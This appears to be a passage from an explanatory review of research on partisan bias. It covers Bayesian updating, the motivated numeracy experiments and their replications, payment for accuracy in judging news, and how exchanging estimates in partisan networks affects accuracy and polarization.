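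The results followed this pattern. Qiao classified more than 60% of participants as Bayesian, because they averaged across the explanations, and about 17% as choosing the single explanation that fitted best. The chance of higher pay raised belief in urn X by only 1.7 percentage points overall, but by 8.4 points among those who chose a single explanation and 0.5 among the Bayesians. An alternative classification method put about a third of participants in the single-explanation group, so its size is uncertain, but the difference between the groups remained.

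Participants in the urn experiment had a few extra dollars at stake rather than a political identity, and they knew the exact contents of every urn. But the same mechanism applies to partisan bias. A weak preference can have a large effect on people who commit to one explanation of the evidence, and a small average effect can hide them. People with more extreme views about the economy were also more likely to commit to one explanation, although that finding comes from a survey that did not pay for accuracy.

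### How much each account explains

Thaler's motive factor gives a rough idea of how much motivated reasoning adds to disagreement when two people see the same evidence. In the earlier example of the temperature graph, unbiased updating narrowed the gap between the Democrat and the Republican from 50 points to 43. If each also applied a factor of 1.2 in favour of their own side, they would end at 0.91 and 0.42, a gap of 49 points. Bias would cancel most of the narrowing, but nearly all of the remaining gap would come from their different prior beliefs.

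The same small factor could matter much more for headlines, because people can tell so little from the wording. In Gawronski and colleagues' study, participants' thresholds for congenial and uncongenial news were 0.80 apart. With their low truth sensitivity, a factor of 1.2 in each direction would be enough to put the thresholds about 0.66 apart. Motivated reasoning as strong as Thaler measured could therefore account for most of the partisan bias in judging news, but so could the honest difference in expectations of about ten percentage points described earlier. Nobody has yet measured both in the same people judging real political news.

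The two accounts are also less separate than they look in the experiments, because motivated reasoning could itself produce different prior beliefs. Suppose two people from opposite parties start with a belief of 0.50 and read ten messages that contain no information. If each message multiplies their odds by 1.2 in favour of their own side, one ends at 0.86 and the other at 0.14. A researcher who first measured their beliefs at that point would record a large difference in priors, and might then find that both responded sensibly to a new graph. It is unknown whether the bias builds up like this, because Thaler's participants saw only one message on each question. His measure of bias explained 13% of the variation in their political beliefs, against 7% for age, gender, race, education, income, religion and how their state had voted combined, but the causation could run in either direction.

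Good evidence limits the effect of bias. Hill's signals were strong enough to bring the parties together despite it, and Little and Nunnari note that if motives affected only people's starting beliefs, enough shared information would eventually bring them into agreement. Current evidence suggests that prior beliefs and distrust explain most of the disagreement that remains after partisans see the same climate data. Motivated reasoning usually has a modest effect on any single update, and it does the most harm when the evidence is weak or people have a case to argue.

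## Reasoning ability and rewards for accuracy

In American surveys, Democrats and Republicans who have more education, know more science or do better on reasoning tests disagree more about climate change, fracking and evolution than other partisans do. This gives little support to the idea that people who reason well show less partisan bias. One might also expect less bias from people who gain something by being right.

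The legal scholar Dan Kahan offers the best-known explanation. An ordinary person isn't harmed by being wrong about climate change, because one person's opinion has no effect on the climate. But someone who disagrees with friends and colleagues about it may lose their trust. People therefore have a reason to read evidence the way their group does, and good reasoners are better at finding a way to do so. If Kahan is right, teaching people to reason better will not reduce disagreement between the parties and may increase it.

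### The same numbers under different labels

Kahan, Dawson and colleagues (2013), in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, tested this idea on 1,111 American adults. Some participants read about a trial of a new skin cream and saw how many patients got better or worse with and without it. They then had to decide whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or to get worse than people who didn't. With the figures that *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* (2024) uses to illustrate the task, the results look like this:

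| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share that got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Participants saw only the four counts, without the last column. To judge the cream, they had to compare the share of patients who got better in each group, which was 75% with the cream and 84% without it. Patients therefore did better without the cream. Comparing the 223 users who got better with the 75 who got worse makes the cream seem to work, but rashes often clear up on their own, so the second row is needed too. Comparing the 223 users who got better with the 107 non-users who did is also misleading, because far more people used the cream, 298 against 128.

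Other participants saw the same counts presented as the results of a ban on carrying concealed handguns, with cities instead of patients and crime instead of rashes. The researchers also swapped the two column headings for half of the participants, so the correct answer was that the ban reduced crime in one version and increased it in the other. The arithmetic was the same throughout, so any extra partisan gap on the gun question had to come from its subject.

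Overall, 59% of participants chose the wrong answer, more than the 50% expected from guessing. Participants took a nine-question test of numeracy, the ability to work with numbers. Among the top tenth of scorers, 75% read the skin-cream table correctly, but only 57% did so for the gun table.

Kahan and colleagues estimated that people with seven right answers on the numeracy test were 45 percentage points more likely to answer the gun question correctly when the correct answer suited their politics. For people with three right answers, the difference was 25 points. The skin-cream question showed no meaningful partisan gap at either level.

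More numerate people read the gun table at least as accurately as others, even when it went against their politics. Among conservative Republicans, high scorers were 21 percentage points more likely than low scorers to notice that the ban had increased crime, but only 3 points more likely to notice that it had reduced crime. Among liberal Democrats, high scorers had a 32-point advantage when the ban had reduced crime and an 11-point advantage when it had increased crime. Kahan and colleagues think that everyone tries a shortcut first and stops if they like the answer; if they don't, they look again, but only the numerate then find the correct one. Numeracy widened the partisan gap in this experiment because it improved accuracy mainly when the correct answer suited people's politics.

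The gap was an estimated 20 points wider among the more numerate, with a margin of error of 16 points, so the true difference could be quite small. Prior beliefs could also explain the pattern, because beliefs about gun control differ by party and people may reasonably check a surprising table more carefully.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Kahan and Ellen Peters repeated the experiment with a new sample and found the same result. Other researchers have had less success. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, list one successful replication by an independent team, in Australia, along with six failures and three mixed results.

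They class *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson, Andersson and colleagues, 2021) as mixed. It had about 3,000 participants and found no general tendency for partisan bias to grow with numeracy. In *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019) gave 746 Western Europeans figures about immigration policy. The participants were biased, but the more numerate were no more polarized than the rest. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, 1,114 Americans read tables about masks, vaccines and lockdowns, and Democrats and Republicans hardly differed.

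Kahan and Peters objected that many of the failed replications used small samples of whoever was available online. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore recruited 2,355 people from a nationally representative American panel that one of the original authors had agreed was good enough. They used the original numbers and assigned each person to one of five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes.

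Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics. More numerate people read it correctly more often, and their advantage was the same whether or not the answer suited their politics. On gun control, the result was the reverse of the original, with a bias of 19 points among the less numerate half and 2 points among the more numerate half. Only about 470 people saw the gun table, and chance could explain the reversal. The combined result for all five topics is therefore stronger evidence, and it gives no sign that numeracy increases bias.

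After Stagnaro and colleagues accounted for people's prior beliefs about the policy, fit with their politics still made a difference of 8 points, while fit with their prior beliefs made a difference of 6. People may partly fall back on their politics when they can't work out the answer. In *Motivated Numeracy*, Lindholm, Isohanni and Svenson (2023) found that simplifying a politically charged number problem significantly reduced bias.

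### Analytic thinkers and Bayes' rule

The number table tests whether people can interpret the data correctly, not what they believe afterwards. In a 1987 study by Ziva Kunda, women who drank a lot of coffee read research linking heavy coffee drinking in women to a disease. They criticised the research more than other readers did, but they also became considerably more worried about getting the disease.

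Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Bayesian or biased*, therefore measured beliefs before and after people received evidence, using a design adapted from Hill's experiment with signals of known reliability. In their first study, 501 Americans judged 16 political statements from fact-checking websites. Half favoured Democrats and half favoured Republicans, and half of each set were true. One true statement was that unemployment had fallen to a 17-year low under Donald Trump, and one false statement was that only 10 cents of every dollar from the Clinton Foundation went to charitable causes.

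Participants gave each statement a probability of being true and then saw the word "TRUE" or "FALSE". They knew that this signal was right two times in three, so "TRUE" had a likelihood ratio of 2. After all 16 statements, they went through them again and gave new probabilities, without a reminder of their first answers or of the signals. For someone who began at 0.60 and saw "TRUE", Bayes' rule gives:

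posterior = (0.60 × 2/3) / (0.60 × 2/3 + 0.40 × 1/3) = 0.75

The benchmark was 0.75, so an answer of 0.80 overshot it by 5 percentage points and an answer of 0.70 fell 5 points short. If reasoning ability magnifies bias, good reasoners should overshoot the benchmark by more than other people do after welcome signals, or fall further short of it after unwelcome ones.

The researchers measured analytic thinking with seven problems from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. People who scored higher ended closer to the Bayesian benchmark, but the relationship was weak. The rank correlation between test scores and distance from the benchmark was −0.20 with distance in percentage points and −0.06 with distance as a ratio.

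High scorers stayed close to the benchmark whether or not a signal favoured their party. Low scorers moved too little after favourable signals and too far after unfavourable ones, as if they were biased against their own party. High scorers therefore moved more than low scorers after favourable signals and less after unfavourable ones, which looked at first like support for Kahan, but the difference came mainly from the low scorers' errors.

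Tappin and colleagues suggest that poor reasoners may have appeared biased against their own side because they answered carelessly. People usually start out thinking that statements favourable to their party are probably true. If they answer carelessly the second time, their already high confidence has more room to fall than to rise, which looks like movement against the party. To check whether careless answers could also explain the main result, the researchers repeated the study with the signals hidden. High scorers were then no closer to the benchmark than low scorers, so their advantage in the first study seems to have come from using the signals better.

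A second study, with 1,004 people, addressed the possibility that good reasoners might agree with everyone else about how to update but disagree about how reliable the signals were. This time the researchers told participants only that the signals were right more often than not, and each person estimated how often. Someone who starts at 0.70, sees "TRUE" and thinks the signals are right 80% of the time should move to 0.90, but only to 0.74 if they think the signals are right 55% of the time. Participants generally moved too little given their own estimates. High scorers again came closer to the benchmark and responded almost equally to welcome and unwelcome signals.

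The results may not carry over to the most divisive issues. The statements were partisan, but none concerned a long-standing conflict such as gun control. One-word signals also gave people who are good at finding flaws much less to criticize than a newspaper column or a scientific report would. Participants had to remember the signals until the second round, so better memory or attention may explain part of the high scorers' advantage.

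### Why educated partisans can still disagree more

These findings don't contradict the surveys. The experiments measure how people respond to one new piece of evidence that everyone sees, while surveys measure beliefs people have formed over years of reading different things. Educated people tend to follow politics more closely, and if they mostly follow sources from their own side, they will see more one-sided evidence than people who pay little attention.

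Suppose four people each give a claim a probability of 0.50. Two of them, on opposing sides, rarely follow the news. Each reads one article from their own side and gives it a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in that side's favour, so they end at 0.60 and 0.40, a gap of 20 points. The other two, also on opposing sides, are keen readers. Each reads four such articles, and they end at 0.84 and 0.16, a gap of 67 points. Now all four see a graph with a likelihood ratio of 2 and update correctly. The gap falls to 18 points between the casual readers and to 63 between the keen ones, so the keen readers still disagree far more even though they used the graph correctly.

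If these readers made a mistake, it was giving too much weight to each story from a partisan outlet. A fully rational reader would realise that such an outlet prints mostly stories that help its side, and would give each one less weight. Better reasoning could help with that, but the experiments by Tappin and colleagues did not test it, because the researchers chose the signals and told participants that the signals were informative. Differences in which outlets people trust could have the same effect as differences in which outlets they read.

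### Belief or cheering

Surveys may also exaggerate disagreement because some people give the answer that favors their party instead of saying what they believe. A Republican who knows that unemployment fell under a Democratic president might still tell an interviewer that it rose. Since people lose nothing by answering a survey incorrectly, researchers have tried paying them for correct answers.

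In 2015, two teams, one led by John Bullock and the other by Markus Prior, published experiments that paid people for correct answers to factual questions about politics and the economy. Payment reduced partisan differences in the answers, so at least some of the usual gap did not reflect firm beliefs. Payment can have this effect by persuading people to admit what they already know or by making them think harder about questions they would otherwise have answered on impulse.

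The timing of the offer helps to separate a reward's effect on what people report from its effect on how carefully they read. Khanna and Sood (2018) announced a reward only after people had seen a table of numbers, so it could mainly affect what they reported. The reward reduced bias among opponents of carrying concealed guns but not among supporters. Chung, Govindan and Pechenkina (2022), in *The effect of incentives on motivated numeracy amidst COVID-19*, announced theirs beforehand, so it could also affect reading. They showed 3,050 Americans a table about mask mandates and offered two-thirds of them $1 for the right answer.

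The dollar made no difference to accuracy. About 42% of participants answered correctly with or without it, fewer than would be expected from guessing. This is evidence against the idea that most of them knew the answer and were hiding it. More numerate people seemed more biased than less numerate ones, by 12 points without payment and 10 with it, but only the difference with payment was statistically significant. Unpaid participants showed the bias only when the numeracy test came after the table, perhaps because taking the test first made them more careful.

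### Payment and the news

Payment works better with headlines, which people can judge without arithmetic. *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information* (Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2023) reports four experiments with 3,364 Americans. Participants judged 16 real headlines, half of them true, each shown with a picture and the name of its source, as on Facebook. Some could earn a dollar for 15 right answers or 50 cents for 13.

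In the first experiment, with 462 people, payment raised the average score from 10.4 to 11.0. Participants saw eight congenial and eight uncongenial headlines. Unpaid participants accepted 1.9 more congenial headlines than uncongenial ones, and paid participants accepted 1.3 more, a reduction of 31%. Nearly all of this reduction came from true stories that suited the other side, of which unpaid participants believed 38% and paid participants 52%. Belief in false stories barely changed. Payment therefore mostly reduced the excessive doubt about uncongenial true stories that earlier studies had found.

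Paid participants may have been guessing what fact-checkers would say, since they knew fact-checkers decided the right answers. Rathje and colleagues tested this in their fourth experiment by replacing the money with a short text about how much people value accuracy and a promise of feedback. Belief in uncongenial true stories rose from 35% to 44%, compared with 49% with payment. This rise suggests that guessing does not fully explain the effect of payment, although the text did not detectably reduce overall partisan bias. Few participants reported giving answers they didn't believe.

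A reward for pleasing one's own side had the opposite effect. In the second experiment, some participants could earn money by predicting which stories members of their party would like, as people do informally when they post on social media. Participants paid for both these predictions and accuracy were worse at telling true stories from false ones than those paid only for accuracy. They were also more willing to share congenial stories than unpaid participants.

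Rathje and colleagues report that payment closed 52% of the accuracy gap between conservatives and liberals. Without payment, conservatives got 9.3 headlines right and liberals 10.9, and payment raised the conservatives' score to 10.1. But this calculation compares paid conservatives with unpaid liberals. Liberals also improved when paid, so the gap between two paid groups would have closed by less. Conservatives seemed to improve more than liberals, though the researchers advise caution about that difference.

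Stein and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion using claims that few people would know. They rewrote 20 findings from academic journals as short messages, reversing the finding in half of them. In the first of three studies, 350 people decided whether to "share" each message, which they were supposed to do if they believed it. Half of the participants gained ten cents for each right decision and lost ten for each wrong one.

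| Share of messages accepted as true | No reward | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Congenial and true | 68% | 66% |
| Uncongenial and true | 40% | 47% |
| Congenial and false | 52% | 42% |
| Uncongenial and false | 26% | 25% |

The reward reduced partisan bias by 34%, so most of the bias remained. In signal detection terms, the averages imply that the gap between the acceptance thresholds for congenial and uncongenial messages shrank from about 0.7 to about 0.5. Truth sensitivity rose from about 0.4 to 0.6, which means people became somewhat better at telling true messages from false ones.

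Ten cents may be too little to make anyone give up a partisan answer. In the second study, with 402 people, Stein and colleagues raised the reward and the penalty to $1.50 each. Bias fell by only 22%. If people had been giving answers they didn't believe to support their side, stakes 15 times as high should have reduced the bias more.

The third study, with 592 people, tested whether participants were unsure and used their politics to break ties. Rejecting a message always paid nothing. In one version, accepting a true message earned $0.50 and accepting a false one cost $1.50, so accepting made sense only for someone at least 75% sure:

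0.50 × p − 1.50 × (1 − p) > 0, so p > 0.75

Paid participants who were guessing should have rejected nearly every message and shown little bias. Yet bias was only 39% lower for true messages and 44% lower for false ones than among unpaid participants. Many participants apparently held their partisan beliefs with some confidence, unless they misjudged the odds or didn't bother to work them out.

Payment removed about 30% of the bias in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues and between 22% and 34% in the first two studies by Stein and colleagues. The two teams differ more in their conclusions than in their data, since one stresses the reduction and the other the bias that remained. An important difference in the materials is that Rathje's headlines had already circulated and carried the names of their sources, so a person who tried harder could remember a story or recognise a reliable outlet.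 The effect of payment looked smaller without the sources, but the study was too small to be sure. Stein's participants had almost nothing to go on except what they already believed about similar claims.

Neither result shows how much bias comes from motivated reasoning. Rathje and colleagues argue that if partisans differed only in their prior beliefs, payment would not change their answers. But payment might also lead people without a partisan motive to search their memory instead of answering from first impressions. Consistent with this, paid participants spent slightly longer on each headline. The bias that remains when people are paid could also come from either motives or prior beliefs.

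### Warmer feelings towards opponents

Researchers can try to weaken the partisan motive itself instead of paying people to be accurate. Affective polarization is the difference between how warmly people feel towards their own party's supporters and towards the other party's. *Affective Polarization and Misinformation Belief* (Jenke, 2024) used surveys from 2020 and found that people with a larger difference were more likely to believe false stories that suited their party and less likely to believe false stories that suited the other. If dislike causes this, making people like their opponents more should reduce the bias.

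In *Reducing affective polarization does not affect false news sharing or truth discernment*, Anderson, Byles and colleagues, including Brendan Nyhan (2026), ran an experiment that improved people's feelings towards opponents relative to their own side. This had no measurable effect on how willing people were to share true or false news, or on the difference between the two, which the team used to measure discernment. A reminder about accuracy modestly improved discernment among people who said they shared political news.

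The experiment is better evidence of causation than Jenke's surveys, but it tested what people would share, not what they believe. Warmer feelings could also reduce partisan bias without changing any of the three results. If people shared fewer stories that suited their own side and more that suited the other, they could still share as much true news and as much false news as before.

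## How exchanging estimates changes a group's accuracy

Seeing other people's estimates of a crime rate or a temperature gives people new evidence, whereas paying them to be accurate only changes their motives. Social learning is the gain in accuracy that comes from seeing these estimates. When many people guess a number independently, some guess too high and others too low, so the average is often closer to the truth than most of the guesses, an effect called the wisdom of crowds. It is less clear that people can benefit from comparing answers with members of their own party, who may all be wrong in the same direction.

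### Averaging one's own estimate with others'

The usual model of such an exchange comes from the statistician Morris DeGroot, who published it in 1974. In the version that Mahjabin and Baten (2025), in *The Wisdom of Intellectually Humble Networks*, use, each person revises like this:

new estimate = a × own estimate + (1 − a) × average of the estimates the person sees

Someone with an a of 1 ignores everyone else's estimates, and someone with an a of 0 adopts their average. This is the same kind of rule as the earlier one for normally distributed beliefs, with that average as the evidence.

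Suppose the true answer is 4.0 and four people guess 3.8, 4.2, 6.0 and 6.0. Their mean is 5.0. Everyone sees the mean, and those who revise move halfway towards it.

| Who revises | New estimates | Mean | Squared error of the mean | Average squared error of individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3.8, 4.2, 6.0, 6.0 | 5.00 | 1.00 | 2.02 |
| Everyone | 4.4, 4.6, 5.5, 5.5 | 5.00 | 1.00 | 1.26 |
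| Only the two inaccurate people | 3.8, 4.2, 5.5, 5.5 | 4.75 | 0.56 | 1.15 |
| Only the two accurate people | 4.4, 4.6, 6.0, 6.0 | 5.25 | 1.56 | 2.13 |

If everyone revises equally, the mean doesn't change. It moves towards the truth only when the less accurate people revise more. If the two accurate people never changed their answers and the other two kept revising, the mean would eventually reach 4.0.

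The second row also shows that individuals can improve when the group's mean does not. Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, explain this with an identity:

average squared error of individuals = squared error of the mean + variance of the estimates

When people's answers become more alike, individuals get more accurate on average unless the squared error of the mean rises by more than the variance falls. Some people can still become less accurate. When everyone revises, the two people who started within 0.2 of the truth end up 0.4 and 0.6 away from it.

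A person who revises less has more influence on the result. In the third row, each accurate person's first guess contributes 31% of the new mean, and each inaccurate person's contributes 19%. Pilgrim and Becker give a general formula:

change in the mean = spread of first guesses × unevenness of influence × correlation between influence and first guess

The spread is the standard deviation of the guesses, and the unevenness is the standard deviation of people's influence divided by its average. In the third row, the spread is about 1.01, the unevenness is about 0.25, and the correlation is −0.99. Multiplying them gives the fall of 0.25. When guesses are widely scattered, even a weak correlation can change the mean a lot.

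In real data, people's initial errors are only weakly correlated with how much they revise. Researchers test for this relationship with a revision coefficient, which measures whether people with larger initial errors revise more after adjusting for their distance from their peers. The adjustment is needed because people with unusual answers have further to move. In data from an experiment with partisans, Mahjabin and Baten found correlations of only −0.12 to −0.19 between a person's initial error and the weight they put on their own answer, so people seem to have only a rough idea of how much they know.

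Pilgrim and Becker tested their identity on six published datasets, with 2,236 trials in which a group answered a question and then exchanged views. People's answers became more alike in 90% of the trials. Those who revised their answers were generally more likely to improve than to get worse, often even when the group's mean got worse. But in groups with one highly connected member, revising was no more likely to help than chance when the mean got worse. The most accurate quarter of participants also tended to benefit, although a category that broad could hide losses among a few real experts.

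### Influential people and wild guesses

A well-connected person who is wrong can make the whole group less accurate. In the example, if the other three people see only the guess of the person who said 6.0 and move halfway towards it, the mean rises from 5.0 to 5.5. If the others see only the guess of the person who said 3.8 and do the same, the mean falls to 4.4. Becker (2018) concludes in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* that the accuracy of such a group depends on its few central members.

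Government Executive's *Groups Are Often Smarter Without 'Opinion Leaders'* (2017) describes an experiment with more than 1,300 people. Some joined networks of 40 in which everyone had the same number of contacts, and others joined networks in which one person was connected to everyone. Damon Centola, one of the researchers, reported that these opinion leaders reduced their groups' accuracy more often than they improved it. He also found that they kept their influence on topics they knew little about.

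Whether leaders help or harm also depends on how people's first guesses are spread out. Estimates of positive quantities often have a long tail, with most answers fairly low and a few very high. Suppose nine people correctly guess 4 and a tenth guesses 100, so their mean is 13.6. Then one member, chosen at random, gets a third of the total influence, and all ten share the rest equally. There is a 90% chance that the chosen member guessed 4, which improves the group's estimate to 10.4, and a 10% chance that the member guessed 100, which raises it to 42.4.

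In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) use this kind of reasoning to explain why earlier experiments had conflicting results. Concentrated influence will probably improve the group's estimate when first guesses have a long upper tail, but equal influence works better when the guesses are close together and mostly too low.

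Almaatouq and colleagues checked this against four earlier experiments, with 2,885 participants in 99 groups. For each of 54 questions, they measured whether a long-tailed or a normal distribution fitted the first guesses better. Most of the distributions had long tails, and groups were more likely to improve after exchanging answers when the tails were longer. This supports the claim about first guesses better than the claim about leaders. They assumed that any exchange makes influence less equal, so they mainly compared groups that exchanged answers with groups that did not.

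They also measured success in the theory by how often concentrated influence improves the estimate, which ignores the size of the mistakes. In the example with ten people, a random leader helps 90% of the time, but the average error is 9.6 with or without one because the rare failures are large enough to cancel the gains. A government that could survive small errors but not a disastrous one might reasonably prefer equal influence.

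### Whose answers partisans use

The averaging model also fails if people give weight to the wrong answers. In *Epistemic spillovers*, Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019) tested whether people prefer advice from political allies even on questions unrelated to politics. Participants judged whether coloured shapes were "blaps", an invented category that in fact followed no rule. They also said whether they agreed with a series of political statements. After each answer, they saw the answer of one of four supposed other people, whom the researchers had simulated.

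Two of these sources agreed with the participant on 80% of the political statements and two on 20%. One source in each pair was right on 80% of the shapes and the other on 50%. Participants then saw new shapes and for each one chose which of two sources to consult. They expected a bonus for doing well, so they had a reason to choose the more accurate source.

| Source | Share of choices, first experiment | Share of choices, second experiment | Rated skill with shapes, first experiment (0–100) | Changed answer after disagreement, first experiment |
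|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political ally, right 80% of the time | 33% | 33% | 75 | 62% |
| Political ally, right 50% of the time | 30% | 27% | 69 | 57% |
| Political opponent, right 80% of the time | 24% | 23% | 63 | 58% |
| Political opponent, right 50% of the time | 13% | 18% | 56 | 42% |

Participants preferred accurate sources, but they also preferred political allies, and they thought the ally who was guessing was better at judging shapes than the opponent who was usually right. They had watched each source judge 20 shapes, and someone who is right 80% of the time is about 47 times as likely to get 16 of 20 right as someone who is guessing. A general belief that political allies are a little more competent would not outweigh this evidence, although participants may not have kept track of who was right.

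The preference for the guessing ally over the accurate opponent was clear only in the first experiment. In the second, chance could explain the difference. Participants reached the choice stage only if they had learned which sources were politically similar to them, which 97 of 154 did in the first experiment and 101 of 186 in the second. They did not have to show that they had learned which sources were accurate. The experiments therefore focused on people who had paid attention to politics, and the effect may be smaller in general. Once participants had consulted the accurate opponent, they followed that source's advice about as often as the guessing ally's, so much of the harm came from not consulting the accurate opponent at all.

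People discount estimates from the other party less when they cannot choose whose estimates they see. In the week before the 2020 American election, Molleman, Gradassi and colleagues (2021), in *Partisan biases in social information use*, asked 221 Democrats and Republicans to predict the vote in 20 states and paid them for accuracy. For each state, participants saw one other person's prediction and party, and could then revise their own prediction.

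On average, participants moved 29% of the way towards the other person's prediction. If two people are equally well informed and make independent errors, each should move halfway, so participants gave their own predictions too much weight whatever the other person's party. They moved further towards predictions from members of their own party and towards predictions that favoured their side. The share of the distance that Republicans moved was about 3 percentage points larger when the other person was a Republican rather than a Democrat. Because the other prediction was usually 15 to 18 points away, this changed a Republican's new prediction by only about half a point.

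Democrats showed no clear preference between the parties. Molleman and colleagues conclude that Republicans drove the bias, but this result was exploratory, and a clear effect in only one group does not establish that the groups differ.

### Exchanging answers within one party

Separating the parties keeps people from discounting the other side, but everyone's peers may then share the same bias. *The wisdom of partisan crowds* (Becker, Porter and Centola, 2019) tested whether people in such one-party networks still become more accurate. Many theories of polarization predict the opposite, because members of a like-minded group would confirm one another's errors. The most biased partisans might also be the least willing to revise their estimates, as in the last row of the first table.

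Becker and colleagues recruited more than 1,000 Americans for two online experiments. They put participants in groups of 35, all Democrats or all Republicans, and connected each person to four others. Everyone answered a factual question, saw their four contacts' average answer, revised, saw the new average and revised again. The eight questions included how unemployment had changed under Barack Obama and how the number of undocumented immigrants had changed over ten years. One experiment also primed participants to think about their party. Control groups answered the same questions repeatedly without seeing anyone's answers, since people may improve just by thinking again.

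Accuracy rose and polarization fell in the one-party networks, with or without the priming. According to George Washington University's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think* (2019), individual beliefs became 35% more accurate. People's answers became more similar both within and across parties, although nobody saw an answer from the other party.

Chuang, Suresh and colleagues (2023), whose paper is also called *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds*, reanalysed these data to compare people with language models playing partisans. The error in the human groups' average answers fell by about 33% of the true value, with a standard error of 7 percentage points. If the true figure were 6, a group whose average began at 12 would end at about 10. The 35% improvement is a different measure, which describes individuals and is relative to their initial error.

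The partisan gap was about a third of the true value, averaged over the three rounds. Chuang and colleagues treated three of the eight questions as having no expected partisan slant and counted the gap on those as zero. Only the other five questions tested partisan bias, and the gap on those was larger than this average. The calculations leave out the 8% of answers that met the original study's criteria for unrealistic values, such as an unemployment rate above 47%.

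Two groups can converge without contact with each other if both move towards the truth. Suppose the four people in the first example are Democrats, with guesses of 3.8, 4.2, 6.0 and 6.0, and four Republicans guess 3.9, 4.1, 8.0 and 8.0. The truth is still 4.0, and the parties' means are 5.0 and 6.0. If the two inaccurate people in each party move halfway towards their own party's mean, the means fall to 4.75 and 5.5. The gap shrinks from 1.0 to 0.75 because both parties have members who know roughly the right answer and stick to it.

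The gap between the parties can grow even when people become more accurate. If only the Democrats in this example revised, their mean would fall to 4.75 while the Republicans' stayed at 6.0, and the gap would grow to 1.25. When both parties are wrong in the same direction, the gap narrows only if the party further from the truth improves more, but when they are wrong in opposite directions, it narrows whenever both improve.

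Individuals can also become more similar to their opponents without any change in the gap between the parties' averages. If two Democrats guess 2 and 6 and two Republicans guess 4 and 8, the average distance between a Democrat and a Republican is 3. If everyone then adopts their own party's mean, that distance falls to 2, but the means are still 4 and 6. Some of the greater similarity between individuals in the experiments could therefore come from people dropping unusual answers. This cannot explain the whole result, since both parties' average answers also moved closer to the truth.

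Still, the improvement may have had little to do with partisan bias. Granovskiy and colleagues (2015) modelled people as first deciding whether to consider their peers' guesses, then adjusting their own toward them in proportion to the difference. In their model, this can remove extreme wrong answers from a group, but it improves the group's performance only when the first guesses are biased. The same process could reduce error among partisans. Someone who overestimates immigration tenfold because they don't know the number would correct the mistake after seeing four more sensible answers from their own party. The parties' estimates would move closer together even if neither party had become less inclined to believe what suits it.

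### Why groups that argue may polarize

The result seems to contradict decades of research on group polarization, in which people often end up with more extreme views after discussing an issue. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024), in *Knowledge through social networks*, describe two main explanations for this shift. One is that discussion exposes people to new arguments, and if most members already lean one way, most of the arguments will too. The other is that people compare themselves with the group and adjust their views to look good or fit in.

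The partisan networks gave both processes little chance to operate. Participants saw numbers without reasons, so they could not persuade each other with one-sided arguments. They also had little to gain socially from taking an extreme position in front of strangers they would never meet. The priming made party membership more prominent, which tends to strengthen group polarization, but it did not give participants a reputation to protect. The experiments therefore show that being grouped with like-minded people does not by itself make people less accurate, but they do not refute the theories about what happens when like-minded people talk.

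The effect of exchanging views also depends on whether people are estimating a number or judging whether a claim is true. In the averaging model, nobody can end up with an estimate more extreme than the most extreme first guess. When people debate whether a claim is true, each new supporter can make them more certain than anyone was at the start. *Computational Agent-based Models in Opinion Dynamics* (2023), a survey of such models, explains that some produce two opposed camps because they assume people move away from views very different from their own. Experiments have given mixed support for that assumption. The survey also found that researchers had not checked most of the theoretical models against any data.

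Hahn and colleagues showed that polarization can arise without this assumption and without any partisan motive. They simulated networks of 30, 60 or 90 people trying to find out whether a claim was true. Everyone began by giving the claim a probability of 0.5 and occasionally received evidence that was more often right than wrong. Those whose belief became strong enough sometimes told their neighbours that the claim was true or false. The neighbours used Bayes' rule but treated every message as independent evidence.

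That last assumption makes people overconfident, because neighbours often repeat what they heard from one another. In one version of the simulation, everyone assumed any source was right 66% of the time, so each message had a likelihood ratio of about 1.9. Eleven messages in the same direction would raise someone's belief from 0.5 to above 0.999, even if they all came from one neighbour repeating a single piece of news.

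In the other version, people judged a source partly by how well its messages fitted their existing beliefs. Under the simulation's starting assumptions, someone who gives the claim a probability of 0.9 and expects a neighbour to be right two times in three would lower that expectation to about 0.55 after hearing the neighbour deny the claim. If other neighbours kept the person's belief at 0.9, a second denial would lower it to about 0.45. From then on, the person would treat the neighbour's denials as evidence that the claim is true. An outside observer might mistake this for a partisan backfire effect, even though the person belongs to no party.

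Hahn and colleagues called a network polarized if at least one person was almost certain that the claim was true and another was almost certain that it was false. They gave every simulated person a counterpart who received the same evidence from the world but never heard from anyone, to isolate the effect of communication. Communication increased polarization in both versions, and judging sources by whether they agreed with one's own beliefs increased it further. Larger networks also polarized more often. A larger network has more chances to contain one extremist of each kind, but a second measure, the largest gap between people's beliefs, showed the same pattern.

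Communication did not always make beliefs less accurate. It helped when the evidence from the world was good and hurt when it was poor.

These simulations show that honest people can polarize, but not how often they do. Real people may notice that their neighbours are repeating the same story, and can ask one another for reasons. Still, neither a split into two camps nor a persistent partisan gap is good evidence of motivated reasoning.

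The simulations and the partisan experiments are also hard to compare because they differ in whose views people could see. Participants in the experiments could see the average answer of all their contacts, including those who were unsure. In the simulations, people spoke only when they were fairly confident, so moderates were silent. Political discussion on social media may be closer to the simulations, since people with strong views have more reason to post.

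Participants in the partisan networks also earned money for accurate answers. In the headline experiments described earlier, payment removed at most about a third of partisan bias, so without it social learning might weaken but not disappear. Becker cautioned that the results may not apply to a group that wants to stir up controversy. Nobody in the networks was trying to mislead the others. A campaigner who knew how the averaging worked could gain more influence over the group than an honest participant by submitting the same extreme number each round.

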